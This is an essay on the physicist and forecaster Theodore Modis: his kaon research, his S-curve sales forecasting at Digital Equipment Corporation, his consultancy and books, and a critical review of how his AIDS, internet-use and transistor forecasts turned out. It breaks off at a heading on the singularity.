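# Theodore Modis: physicist, business forecaster and critic of the technological singularity

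## Who is Theodore Modis, and what did he do as a physicist?

Theodore Modis (born 1943) is a Greek physicist and business forecaster who lives in Lugano, Switzerland. He took his doctorate at Columbia University and worked on particle-physics experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. He then went into industry, first at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and later with his own consultancy, Growth Dynamics. Business forecasters read him for his idea that whatever grows in competition follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. He has applied it to product sales, epidemics, energy use and, later, the history of the universe.

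He has a second group of readers because he concludes from that idea that the technological singularity cannot happen. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period around 2045 when technical change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil predicts it by extending exponential trends, especially in computing, but Modis denies that those trends will stay exponential.

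| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1943 | Birth in Florina, a small town in northwestern Greece |
| 1961 or 1962 | Full scholarship to the United States, at eighteen |
| 1973 | Brookhaven paper on a rare decay of the K meson |
| 1976 | Paper testing quantum theory with K mesons |
| No dates in his author notes | Research at CERN; about ten years at DEC, heading a group of management-science consultants; founding of Growth Dynamics in Geneva |
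| 1991 | Seat on the advisory board of the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* |
| 1992 | First book, *Predictions* |
| 1998–2001 | Professor at DUXX, a leadership school in Monterrey, Mexico |
| 2002 | First journal article on the growth of complexity and change |
| 2020 | Memoir |

Much of this account rests on Modis's word alone. His memoir, *Science with Street Value* (Modis, 2020), tells his life in the third person as the story of "Ted" and gives real names only to public figures, so the minor characters are hard to check. The publisher's author note for the memoir and the one on the bookseller AbeBooks' page, *Theodore Modis*, agree almost word for word on the scholarship, the degrees and the order of the jobs, so they amount to one source, presumably Modis himself. Neither note gives a calendar year. The physics is easier to check because he published it with co-authors.

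### From Thessaloniki to Brookhaven

Modis attended secondary school at Anatolia College, an American-founded school in Thessaloniki, then went to Columbia intending to become a physicist. He earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in physics there. His doctoral supervisor was Jack Steinberger, who later shared a Nobel Prize.

By his own account, Modis lost his enthusiasm for physics early. At school he had been drawn to classical physics, where everything followed cleanly, as in Euclid's geometry. Two years into Columbia he encountered atomic physics and disliked it because it involved too many approximations, left too many questions open, and used methods that reminded him of kitchen recipes. He carried on because, he writes, not becoming a physicist "was not an option".

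For his doctoral research he joined a group preparing a large experiment at Brookhaven. As he remembers it, the group also included Steinberger, three postdoctoral researchers and one other student. They studied the neutral K meson, or kaon, an unstable particle with no electric charge and about half the mass of a proton. Neutral kaons come in a short-lived and a long-lived kind. Physicists make them in accelerators by firing protons at a target. If the detector is far enough away, the short-lived kaons decay before reaching it, and nearly all those that arrive are long-lived.

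Most long-lived kaons decay into three particles. The group looked for a much rarer decay into only two muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, with opposite charges. To measure its branching ratio, the share of all decays that go this way, they had to count both the muon pairs and the kaons, and both counts were difficult.

The muon pairs are hard to identify because another kaon decay can mimic them. This common decay produces a pion, a muon and a neutrino, and the pion can itself turn into a muon in flight. The neutrino escapes undetected and carries away energy, so the energies and directions of the two visible tracks don't add up to the mass of a kaon. Experimenters can use this mismatch to reject the event.

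Neutral kaons leave no tracks, so the group could not count them directly. Instead, it counted a different decay in the same beam, in which the long-lived kaon becomes two charged pions. Physicists already had a figure for how often that happens. Cronin's Nobel lecture, *CP Symmetry Violation* (1980), gives the share from the original discovery as about 2 in every 1,000 charged decays. So 2,000 pion pairs stand for roughly a million kaons that decayed into charged particles. A pion pair also leaves much the same trace as a muon pair, two oppositely charged tracks from a single point, so dividing one count by the other cancels some of the error from the detector's imperfections.

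In *Observation of the Decay KL0→μ+μ-*, Carithers, Modis and colleagues (1973) reported six muon pairs above a negligible background and a branching ratio of 11 × 10⁻⁹, or one decay in about 90 million. To see six events at that rate, the experiment had to be sensitive to roughly 550 million decays.

Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, which is about 2.4 for six events. Chance alone made the early figure uncertain by some 40 percent, so anything between about 6.5 and 15.5 (in the same units) would have been unsurprising. Two decades later, *Measurement of the branching ratio for the rare decay K0(L) → mu+mu-* (1994) reported 6.86 ± 0.37 from 707 candidates. The early value was about 60 percent higher, but it was still a respectable measurement because the later value falls within its error. People who do this kind of work learn to distrust numbers given without an error.

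The 1973 paper had nine authors, including Steinberger and James Christenson. Christenson had worked with James Cronin on the discovery of the pion decay used for comparison. *Further Observation of the Decay KL0→μ+μ-*, by Weilhammer, Carithers and colleagues (1973), was a follow-up on the muon decay, but Modis is not among its authors.

Modis also co-wrote *Test of the quantum-theoretical behavior of the K0–K̄0 system* (Carithers, Christenson and colleagues, 1976). Six of its seven authors had also written the 1973 paper. The seventh was the physicist P. H. Eberhard, who had proposed in the early 1970s that experimenters could test some basic postulates of quantum theory directly. Neutral kaons suit such a test because a kaon and its antiparticle turn into each other as they travel, and quantum theory gives an exact rule for how the mixture changes with time. Any departure from the rule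 should show up in the decays.

There is little public record of Modis's time at CERN. According to the author notes, he was there after Brookhaven, but they don't give an experiment, group or year. He also had a post at the University of Geneva. The record clearly shows that he was a working member of a strong kaon group in the early and mid-1970s, but it contains much less about how his time in physics ended.

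### What he took from physics

One scene in the memoir bears on Modis's later work. A postdoctoral researcher offered the two students a quarter if they could write down the state of the neutrino produced in a kaon decay. They spent half an hour at the blackboard, adding terms to a simple equation until it became complicated. Steinberger walked in, looked at it and said, "It is probably not far from the truth."

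Modis objected that the description was so complicated and that the great man thought it only probably close. He preferred the physics of gases. Nobody can follow the separate molecules in a container, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict what the gas will do. Someone who thinks this way will be comfortable forecasting a computer's total sales without a theory of any single buyer. Modis was 77 when he published the story, though, and may have made it neater in hindsight.

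Modis describes some of his other habits himself. In *Predictions* he describes scientific method as observation, prediction and verification, with a hypothesis becoming a law when its predictions come true. He adds that simpler laws are more fundamental and apply more widely. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists what he expects of serious work: attention to natural laws, precise definitions, careful checking of data, and estimates of uncertainty. He also objects to judging a curve by its correlation with the data, as many forecasters do, because two straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly flat, correlate perfectly even though each is a terrible description of the other. He prefers the physicist's chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and data after scaling each gap by its expected error.

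### The logistic curve

He settled on the logistic law, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to how much growth has already happened and to how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field are an old example from biology. Few rabbits are born while the population is small, and once the field holds nearly all the rabbits it can feed, little grass is left for more. The population grows fastest when it reaches half the number the field can feed, because there are plenty of parents and still plenty of grass.

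Write X for the population at time t and M for the ceiling, the final level at which the curve flattens. The law is then

dX/dt = (a/M) · X · (M − X)

and its solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

where t0 is the time of the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Plotted against time, X makes a stretched letter S, hence the name S-curve. The rate dX/dt makes a bell shape, and this is the logistic life cycle, for instance a product's sales per quarter as it catches on and fades.

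Early on, X is tiny and M − X is almost equal to M, so the law reduces to dX/dt = aX. This is exponential growth, in which X rises by the same percentage in every period, and it is why the beginning of an S-curve looks explosive. Modis illustrates this with M = 100, a = 0.1 and t0 = 50, and draws the S-curve beside the exponential it resembles at the start, 100e^(0.1(t − 50)).

| t | S-curve | Exponential |
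|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 31 | 13 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 95 | about 2,000 |

At t = 20 the two curves are hard to tell apart. By t = 31 the exponential is 15 percent higher, and Modis expects most readers to agree that nobody could still confuse them. His judgment is about clean curves, and real data are noisier.

By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the early part of a process learns almost nothing about where it will stop, but may learn a lot by fitting one to half of it. If the ceiling is really 1,000 and the midpoint is at t = 73, with the same a, this second curve is at about 5.0 at t = 20, compared with 4.7 for the first. Ordinary measurement error would hide that difference of about 5 percent, even though the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. By t = 50 the second curve is at 91 and the first is at 50, so the two are easy to tell apart.

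Modis wanted to know how accurately an S-curve could be recovered from imperfect data, and he tested this as a particle physicist would. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2025), a reader's blog post of excerpts from *Predictions*, includes his description of the test. He and Alain Debecker wrote a program that generated artificial "historical" data along known S-curves, added random errors, and then tried to recover the original curves. They varied the number of points, the size of the errors and the portion of the curve the data covered. The program ran over a weekend and produced more than forty thousand fits.

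The resulting rule of thumb is that if the data cover about half of the life cycle and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the true ceiling will be within 20 percent of the forecast nine times in ten. Their fits also showed that when the estimated growth rate is too low, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high, and vice versa.

A major limitation of the study is that all its artificial data came from S-curves. The 20 percent is the error you can expect if a process really is logistic. The study doesn't show whether sales, oil production, or anything else follows a logistic curve.

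Modis is much less cautious on that question. In *Predictions* he grants that economists and meteorologists would change a model if the evidence went against it. But for natural growth in competition he holds that "the theory is fundamental", so if the data don't fit, someone must have applied it wrongly. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* gives the passage with its page number. Sometimes he is surely right, for example when an analyst has defined a market too narrowly and left out a competing product, but a forecaster who can always blame the application will never find out if the theory itself is wrong.

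It is also an odd lesson to draw from kaon physics, because his group counted kaons using a decay into pions that CP symmetry had ruled out. Under CP symmetry, the laws of physics would stay the same if one swapped particles for antiparticles and reflected everything in a mirror. Cronin and his colleagues found the forbidden decay in about 2 cases out of 1,000, and physicists stopped treating the symmetry as an exact law.

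## How did he come to forecast with S-curves at Digital Equipment Corporation?

Modis moved from particle physics to DEC between 1976, when he was still publishing on kaons, and 1985, when he was charting the company's sales. His author notes give no reason for the move. He may have left physics because of his early disappointment with it, but that is a guess.

According to *Recession, S-curves and Digital Equipment Corporation*, two engineers from MIT founded DEC in 1957, and by 1988 it was the second largest computer company in the world. It became known for minicomputers, which were cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department that couldn't afford a mainframe.

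The note on AbeBooks describes Modis as the head of a group of management science consultants, while Ingram Academic's note on *fortune favors the bold* calls him only a consultant. Management science uses mathematical models to help managers make decisions, such as how much to produce. The notes don't describe the group's projects, but his own writings show that part of his work was fitting curves to product sales and taking the forecasts to the marketing staff. He was probably based in Geneva, where he had earlier held a university post and later set up Growth Dynamics. According to both notes, he founded that company ten years after he started at DEC, so he had left DEC by about 1995.

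Modis began fitting S-curves around 1985. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote that he had been fitting them for 22 years, at two or three a day. The table of contents of his memoir, posted by its publisher ibidem, lists the chapter "Management Science" directly before "The S-Shaped Adventure". That order is consistent with his having encountered the method through his job.

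### Fisher, Pry and Marchetti

The method was already more than a decade old. In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, two researchers at General Electric, published *A simple substitution model of technological change*. As Modis describes it, they used the logistic function to measure how new technologies spread through society. They treated an old and a new technology as rivals for the same job. If F is the new one's share of the market, the model is

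F / (1 − F) = e^(a(t − t0))

The left side is the ratio of new to old. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can plot the ratio on semilogarithmic paper and extend the line with a ruler. The ceiling is known, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the forecaster only has to estimate the steepness a and the midpoint t0.

In *Predictions*, Modis (1992) turned this into advice for the owner of a hamburger stand with a new competitor across the street. The owner should keep a running count of both stands' sales since the rival opened and plot the rival's count divided by his own. If the points form a straight line, he should start looking for another business. For example, if the ratio starts at one to nine and doubles every month, the rival's share of all hamburgers sold rises from 10 percent to 18, 31, 47 and 64 percent over four months. If the line flattens instead,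 the rival probably won't take the whole market.

Modis learned the wider use of S-curves from Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. According to the excerpts from *Predictions* in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)*, the leader of IIASA's energy project asked Marchetti to forecast energy demand at a time of fierce competition for oil. Marchetti first looked for what physicists call invariants, quantities that stay constant while everything around them changes. He also noticed that product sales grow much as animal populations do, so he borrowed the equations that the mathematician Vito Volterra had written for competing species.

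In his own account in *The Future*, Marchetti (1991) says he started in 1975 with the world energy market, plotting the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas over more than a century. Two numbers were enough to define each source's curve at the outset, and the data never strayed from the curves by more than a few percent. To test the method, he fitted the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 only and extended them by fifty years. The predicted share of oil in 1970 was within 2 or 3 percent of the real one, despite the Second World War, and the forecast for coal was about as accurate. The forecast was less accurate for gas, which had only 2 percent of the market in 1920. Marchetti found that growth rates usually settle down only above 5 percent.

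The oil result is impressive, but Marchetti already knew the outcome he was forecasting. He could choose which twenty years to fit, and he doesn't report how well other periods would have worked. He also admitted that a new source such as nuclear energy can enter later and take share from all the others.

Marchetti went on to analyse about a thousand cases, including ship engines, cathedrals and the victims of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. In one case, mainframe computers in Japan, there was no direct rival against which to calculate a share, so he had to estimate the ceiling from the data. He got about 140,000 machines, with saturation around 1995. Forecasting the sales of a single computer model also requires estimating the ceiling this way.

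Modis took from Marchetti the idea that a product is a species filling a niche. Computer models compete because customers can spend their money only once, so a new model reduces sales of an older one. Modis also adopted Marchetti's rule of ignoring what people think and say and looking only at what they do, which Marchetti thought normal for a physicist and "very arrogant for an economist". The rule proved useful against marketing departments.

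He was less impressed by Marchetti's bolder claims. Marchetti told him that people everywhere are happiest when they travel about 70 minutes a day, and that prisoners pace their cells to make up the quota. When Modis suggested that anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti agreed and extended the claim to anything that begins and ends. Modis thought this too permissive, since even a straight line will pass for an S-curve if one ignores the curve's two ends. He asked for a well-defined species that can multiply and a limited resource for its members to compete over. He makes an exception when the data already closely follow a large section of an S-curve, and accepts the fit itself as evidence that the process is logistic.

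### The VAX 11/750

The first computer Modis tried the method on was the VAX 11/750, one of DEC's successful early minicomputers. He fitted the S-curve to the running total of units sold, because that total stops rising once the product's market fills up. From the fitted curve, he could estimate how many machines the company would ever sell and when quarterly sales would peak and fade.

The graph in *Predictions* has 28 quarterly points, all close to the curve. Modis can't have had all of them when he made the forecast in 1985, because DEC introduced the machine only in October 1980. If twelve of the points cover the three years of sales after the forecast, he had about sixteen.

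He concluded from the curve that the product was phasing out. Most of the marketers disagreed vehemently. They thought seasonal effects could explain some of the recent low sales, but this was a weak argument, since the sixteen quarters of data covered every season four times. They also planned to advertise and repackage the machine, which was a better objection because nobody could know in 1985 what the new campaign would do. Sales still followed his curve over the next three years.

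Modis argued that promotion, price changes and competition had been present throughout the product's life, so the curve already reflected their effect, and the new campaign was just more of the same. He concluded that marketers believe they are shaping the future when they are only keeping sales on an established course, much as sweating and shivering keep the body at its normal temperature. He thought managers would suffer less stress if they knew how little choice they had.

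One minicomputer is limited evidence for the method. The forecast was right, and it was useful because the people who knew the product best expected something else. But DEC was bringing out newer machines at the time, including the small MicroVAX II in 1985, and anyone who knew the company's plans might have guessed that the 750 would soon be replaced. We also can't tell from the sales record what would have happened without the campaign, which may have done nothing or may have held up sales that would otherwise have fallen faster. Modis calls the case a "showcase". Judging the method would require the results for every product he tried, and he admits that later data overturned some of his excellent fits.

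When marketers asked Modis whether his forecast was what would happen if they did nothing, he would reply that it was what would happen if they went on doing the same kinds of things. If they asked about a powerful new product from a competitor, he would ask how often that had happened in the years his data covered. They always answered "many times", so he told them that such launches were a natural circumstance and the curve already allowed for them. Only something without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, gave a valid reason to doubt the forecast.

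The reply is clever and often correct, but it requires the forecaster to know which future events will be like past ones, and DEC's history shows how hard that is. *Recession, S-curves and Digital Equipment Corporation* describes a company that followed the S-curve of technology for its first thirty years, then missed personal computers and workstations in the late 1980s and had disappeared ten years after its peak. Competitors had launched powerful products before, so the personal computer was a natural circumstance by Modis's test, but it did far more damage than the earlier products.

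### Can anyone estimate a ceiling early?

The standard objection to forecasts like the one for the VAX is that they depend on an estimated ceiling. Fisher and Pry knew their ceiling in advance, but Modis had to estimate the final number of machines sold from sales so far, and an estimate made too early would have been almost worthless.

The ratio of a logistic curve X to the exponential it resembles at the start is exactly 1 − X/M, where M is the curve's ceiling. So a curve that has reached 5 percent of its ceiling is only 5 percent below the exponential.

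More data points help slowly, because independent random errors shrink with the square root of the number of points, so halving the error takes four times as many. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same points, and early on a slight bend towards a ceiling looks much like slightly slower growth. Waiting for the curve to bend usually helps more than measuring its beginning more often.

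Modis and Alain Debecker measured the uncertainty in S-curve fits by running fits to artificial data over a weekend. They published the full results in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). Repeating a fit many times under the same conditions shows how much the estimates of the ceiling, steepness and midpoint vary, and so how large an error to expect at a given confidence level.

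They turned the results into look-up tables. A forecaster can use the error on the data points and the length of the historical period to look up the uncertainty on each of the three values, even before fitting a curve. This can help him decide, for instance, whether to wait for another two years of data.

The published versions differ slightly. The abstract of Modis's preprint mentions some 35,000 fits, while the book mentions over 40,000. Both give the rule of thumb 90 percent confidence, but Modis quoted it with 95 percent in 2007. The 90 percent figure is safer to use.

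A bigger difficulty is that using the tables requires an error for each data point, which outside a laboratory is often a guess. When Modis updated his curve for American AIDS deaths after ten years, he found that the old data had been restated, with some values differing by up to 80 percent. Even when a count is exact, the relevant error is how far each point strays from the natural trend. For example, it is certain that no Nobel prizes were awarded in some of the war years, but those years still lie far below the curve.

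Modis also found that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "all this within reason". The correction may well be sensible, but two careful people can get different ceilings from the same data, and the tables give the error of a single fit, not of the highest of several. Even with the correction, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years, though he pointed out that this was within the expected error. More recently, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves and develops a Bayesian alternative, which combines the data with regularities from earlier technologies.

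Modis's most extreme use of the tables concerns world population. In his 2012 chapter on the singularity, he fitted an S-curve to population figures since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by 2700. He put the curve at 23 percent of its ceiling and the uncertainty at up to 75 percent, with 90 percent confidence. He admitted that a date so far off suits fiction better than science, but noted Marchetti's calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people.

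The numbers are inconsistent. About 6 billion people were alive in 2000, which is a third of one percent of 1.75 trillion. If 6 billion were 23 percent of the ceiling, the ceiling would be about 26 billion. Even an error of 75 percent would only lower 1.75 trillion to about 440 billion. And if the curve had covered only a third of one percent of its course, it would be a third of one percent below the exponential. Ancient population estimates are far too rough to reveal that difference, so the data would contain practically no information about a ceiling.

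The same chapter includes another S-curve for world population, fitted to the years 1900 to 2009, which stays below 10 billion through 2100. Modis reconciles the two curves by suggesting that further S-curves may follow the present one. That is possible, but the choice of starting date changed the ceiling by a factor of more than a hundred, and the 75 percent figure doesn't account for that choice.

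## What did he build after DEC, and how have his forecasts fared?

After DEC, Modis sold his method to other companies. He founded his consultancy, Growth Dynamics, in Geneva, probably by about 1995. The earliest dated record of the firm is a 1997 article with a Geneva address. The firm's books give Geneva as their place of publication in 1999 and 2000, and Lugano from 2005. Most of his singularity papers come from this later period and give an address in Massagno, on the edge of Lugano.

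Growth Dynamics sells strategic forecasting and management consulting. In a review of one of Modis's books, the consultant Charles Bacon lists AT&T, the medical company Baxter, the World Health Organization and Modis's former employer, DEC, as clients. With a colleague, Vasco Almeida, Modis also made phone apps that forecast share prices by treating companies as competing species. Another of his apps is about biorhythms, the idea that people's energy and mood run in fixed cycles from birth, but controlled studies have found no support for it.

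### What a client could buy

The best public account of the consulting method is in Modis (1997), in *Genetic Re-Engineering of Corporations*. A single S-curve describes a product that has its market to itself, or all the products in a market taken together. A client usually wants to know what a particular rival will do to its sales. For this Modis used the Volterra–Lotka equations, the ones Marchetti had borrowed from biology. For a product X with a rival Y, the growth law becomes

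dX/dt = aX − bX² + cXY

and Y has a matching equation with its own three constants. Here a measures how fast the product multiplies, b how quickly it fills its own market, and c what the rival's presence does to it. If c is zero, this is the logistic law again. If c is negative the rival takes sales away, and if it is positive the rival helps.

The signs of the two c's determine the type of market. Two phone companies harm each other, as rabbits and sheep do when they eat the same grass. Software and hardware help each other. Car sales increase sales of car accessories, but accessory sales don't affect car sales. Modis compares television and cinema to a predator and its prey, because television used cinema's films while cinema lost its audience. Unlike rabbits and sheep, companies can change the type of relationship they have, and Modis sold advice on how to do it.

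His example is the fountain pen. Ballpoints arrived in the American market in 1951, and until 1973 fountain-pen makers lost one customer for every two that ballpoints gained. The makers cut their average price to as low as 72 cents, with no measurable effect on ballpoint sales. Then they gave up competing and turned the fountain pen into a luxury. The average price reached $3.50 by 1980, and ballpoints stopped taking sales from fountain pens. Modis fitted his equations to these events after they had happened, and anyone could have told the story without them. The equations do let him estimate what would have happened if the makers had moved to the luxury market five years earlier. He concludes that they would be selling many more pens, but no one can check this.

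Modis forecast the competition between two Greek mobile phone firms, Telestet and Panafon, which launched at the same time. Telestet took an early lead. Using sales up to the end of 1995, Modis estimated that each Panafon sale reduced Telestet's sales by 0.8, while each Telestet sale reduced Panafon's by only 0.6. He concluded that Panafon would lead within a few months, and by mid-1996 it did. This was a small success. The question had only two possible answers, and he was estimating six constants from perhaps twenty quarterly figures, because each firm had been selling for only two or three years.

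The article appeared in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, which later gave it an award for the outstanding paper of the year. Modis has sat on the journal's advisory board since 1991, and it has published much of his work, including the study of uncertainties in S-curve fits. The journal is a sympathetic venue for work on S-curves, though that doesn't make the papers wrong.

Modis also taught occasionally at Columbia, the University of Geneva and the European business schools INSEAD and IMD, according to the biographical note to Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He taught at Webster University as well. His only longer post was a professorship at DUXX, a leadership school in Monterrey, from 1998 to 2001.

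### The books

| Year | Book | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | *Predictions* | Simon & Schuster |
| 1998 | *Conquering Uncertainty* | McGraw-Hill |
| 1999 | *An S-Shaped Trail to Wall Street* | Growth Dynamics |
| 2000 | *Predictions: 10 Years Later* | Growth Dynamics |
| 2005 | *Bestseller Driven* | Growth Dynamics |
| 2013 | *Natural Laws in the Service of the Decision Maker* | Growth Dynamics |
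| 2013 or 2014 | *An S-Shaped Adventure* | Growth Dynamics |
| 2018 | *Decision-Making for a New World* | Campus |
| 2018 | *Fortune Favors the Bold* | ibidem |
| 2020 | *Science with Street Value* | ibidem |

Modis published five of the ten himself. In *Predictions*, the most ambitious of them, he applies S-curves to almost anything people do, including crime, energy use and composing music, and argues that society follows these curves whatever individuals intend. He also argues that boom and depression follow a 56-year cycle.

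*Conquering Uncertainty* is a narrower book for managers that compares stages of growth to the four seasons. Growth is slow in winter, picks up in spring, peaks in summer and slows in the fall. In a later summary, Modis advised companies to innovate in winter, invest and learn in spring, change as little as possible in summer, and cut costs in the fall while preparing the next product. His rule for timing is that the new product should have reached about 3 percent of its growth when the old one has reached about 90 percent.

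In *An S-Shaped Trail to Wall Street* he treats the New York Stock Exchange as an ecosystem. His two returns to *Predictions* are more useful for judging him because they revisit his old forecasts. According to the blurb on the Innovation Show's podcast page, *An S-Shaped Adventure 1 with Theodore Modis*, the twenty-year return compares the predictions with actual data, "something, forecasters generally refrain from doing". That's true, and the comparison is to his credit. But Modis (2013) published *An S-shaped adventure* himself, so he chose the forecasts, graded them and printed the result. Golden and Zantek provided an outside check in 2004 when they published the failure of his Nobel laureate forecast in his own journal, and he replied that he had "simply been unlucky".

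The memoir, *Science with Street Value*, is more about ideas than forecasts. It follows "Ted" from CERN to a circle of friends who discuss the philosopher George Gurdjieff, and then to his later career working with S-curves.

### What reviewers thought

The sociologist Kenneth Land wrote the most prominent review of *Predictions*, "S-Curves Everywhere", published in *Science* in February 1993. Land was impressed by the 56-year cycles. He thought Modis had more extensive and compelling evidence for them, and for the bunching of innovations, than the economists Nikolai Kondratieff and Joseph Schumpeter, who had proposed such ideas earlier.

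Others found the cycles the weakest part of the book. The Kirkus reviewer pointed out that Modis also matched them to eclipses, sunspots and the holes at Stonehenge, and complained of selective data, blurred time periods and too little room for chance. The Publishers Weekly reviewer compared parts of the book to "an intellectual parlor game". Land may be right that Modis had better evidence than Kondratieff, but Kondratieff's evidence was weak. Two centuries of economic records contain fewer than four cycles of 56 years, and someone free to choose which booms, inventions and wars to count can easily find events that fit so few cycles.

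Charles Bacon's review of *Conquering Uncertainty* is the most balanced. Bacon thought most managers should learn something from the book and considered using its techniques in his own firm. He also expected most readers to see it as an "immodest promotional overture" for Modis's consulting and to be frustrated by how little evidence it gave. He raised good practical objections, including that managers often can't tell which season they are in and that a company with several products may be in several at once.

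Reviews of the memoir were mixed. The publisher's page quotes Kirkus Reviews as calling it "An intellectually intriguing ... account", omitting the words "if sometimes-dry". In a reader review on NetGalley, a site that distributes advance copies, David Wineberg called the third-person narration artificial and said that the 56-year cycle has no basis in physics.

Wineberg also doubted Modis's claim that Mozart had written 90 percent of his music when he died at 35. The standard catalogue has 626 works, so a 90 percent share would mean Mozart had only about 70 left to write. According to Physics World's account of the scientist Vaclav Smil's arguments, extending such curves to age 50 gives totals from fewer than 800 works to more than 1,300. With a range that wide, the curves are of very little use for estimating what he would have written. Counting works also gives a short dance the same weight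 as *The Magic Flute*, which Mozart finished in his last year.

### AIDS in the United States

When Modis was writing *Predictions*, AIDS deaths were rising almost exponentially, and some people feared for human survival. He fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths as a share of all American deaths up to 1988. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3 percent, which it would nearly reach by 1994.

Numerically, the forecast was very good. AIDS deaths peaked in 1995 at around 50,000, or about 2.2 percent of all deaths. He also made the forecast at a sensible time. AIDS caused somewhat under 1 percent of deaths in 1988, well over a third of his ceiling, so the curve had already started to bend. It is puzzling that the fit was so close, given how heavily the old figures were later revised.

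The share then fell from that ceiling by more than half within two years. In the early 2020s, HIV caused fewer than 5,000 of roughly 3 million deaths a year, about 0.15 percent. Modis describes this fall as a second, downward S-curve reflecting better medication. He argues that the share had levelled off earlier because American society limited the disease through "subconscious collective concern" and because causes of death compete in a way that protects society as a whole. In his view, a place just above 2 percent "had been reserved" for AIDS.

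The timing of infections is enough to explain the levelling-off. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that new infections peaked in the mid-1980s at about 130,000 a year and had fallen by more than half by the early 1990s. Gay men had changed their sexual behavior, blood banks had begun screening in 1985, and the virus had already reached many of the people at highest risk. An untreated infection typically took about ten years to become AIDS, so deaths were bound to level off around the mid-1990s. They then fell sharply after combination drug treatment arrived in 1996.

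Some of this fits Modis's account. An epidemic that runs out of people to infect is a standard case of logistic growth, and when people protect themselves because their friends are dying, society is in a plain sense regulating itself. But they did it knowingly, and many campaigned for it. Competition among causes of death is harder to believe, because most of the victims were young adults who would otherwise have been unlikely to die at that age. And if societies protect themselves in this way, it's hard to see why that didn't happen in South Africa, where AIDS caused well over a third of deaths in the mid-2000s.

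According to Publishers Weekly, Modis also predicted that a cure was unlikely before yearly deaths had dropped sharply. That was literally correct, since there is still no general cure, but effective drugs came before the drop and caused it.

Modis gives another example of self-regulation. American deaths in car accidents stayed around 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s to 1980, despite huge changes in cars, roads and laws, and he took this as the level society tolerates. The rate has since fallen to about 12. He attributes the decline to people flying instead of driving. But Americans now drive about twice as many miles a year as they did in 1980, so safer cars, seat belts and less drunk driving explain the decline much better, and it looks as if there never was a fixed level.

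### Internet use

In 2005 Modis announced the end of the internet rush. In the figures he repeated in 2012, internet use had a ceiling of 72 percent of people in the United States, which he thought the country had already reached, and not much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, use would grow from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. He suggested that Europe's ceiling might be lower than America's because Europeans accept less change, noting that they own fewer cars and never went to the moon.

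Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put American use at around 92 percent and still rising. Use in the European Union is also above 90 percent, so the cultural gap has almost disappeared.

The forecast for the rest of the world was less accurate. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that counts internet users, estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. Excluding Americans and Europeans, about 65 percent of the world's population was online, twice his ceiling of 33 percent. The share had passed that ceiling around 2014.

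Modis hedged his forecast by writing that internet use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor, once they had the infrastructure, education and living standards for it. He expected about a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve, but the slow decade never came. Cheap smartphones, which could not have appeared in his data from the early 2000s, let hundreds of millions of people go online without a computer or a telephone line.

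Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, acknowledge that Modis called the forecast notional and knew that new data could change the curve. They object to his method. They argue that a logistic curve is reasonable for a percentage of a population, because a percentage has a built-in maximum. In a long historical process, they argue, the events that matter most come from outside the model, and a method that assumes a natural limit from the start "assumes what it tries to explain". The internet forecast is worse for Modis than they make it sound, because it was the kind of case they consider suitable, with a built-in maximum of 100 percent. He instead used the lower maximum that his fit gave him, and may well have shown the bias toward low ceilings that he warns other forecasters about.

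His forecast is also hard to disprove, because any growth beyond 72 percent can be explained as the start of another S-curve. That explanation wouldn't have helped a manager who had built a business on the first ceiling.

### Transistors

In 2012 Modis predicted that the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors would rise at most eightfold. The number had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, the pattern known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, expected three more generations of chips, which would mean three doublings, or an eightfold rise. Modis thought the actual increase would be smaller, because growth along an S-curve slows gradually.

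He supported this with a graph of an S-curve, but he had constrained the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, so the graph illustrates his assumption and is not evidence for it. He couldn't have derived a ceiling from the data anyway, since by his own estimate the process had covered only about 12.5 percent of its course. He also pointed to a single processor, Poulson, which Intel was about to announce, as a sign that the trend was bending.

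Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max passed it in 2021 with 57 billion, and the M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, thirty times as many as Poulson. Apple's chips include a graphics processor, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth. But doubling every two years would have given about 140 billion by 2023, and the M3 Max is much closer to that than to 25 billion.

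Modis was right that Intel would slow down. In the late 2010s, the company took about five years, instead of the usual two, to move from one generation of its manufacturing process to the next. But TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Apple's chips, kept advancing. Modis had drawn his curve from Intel's processors, and he mistook the limits of one company for the limits of the technology.

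## How did he come to write about the singularity, and what did he argue?

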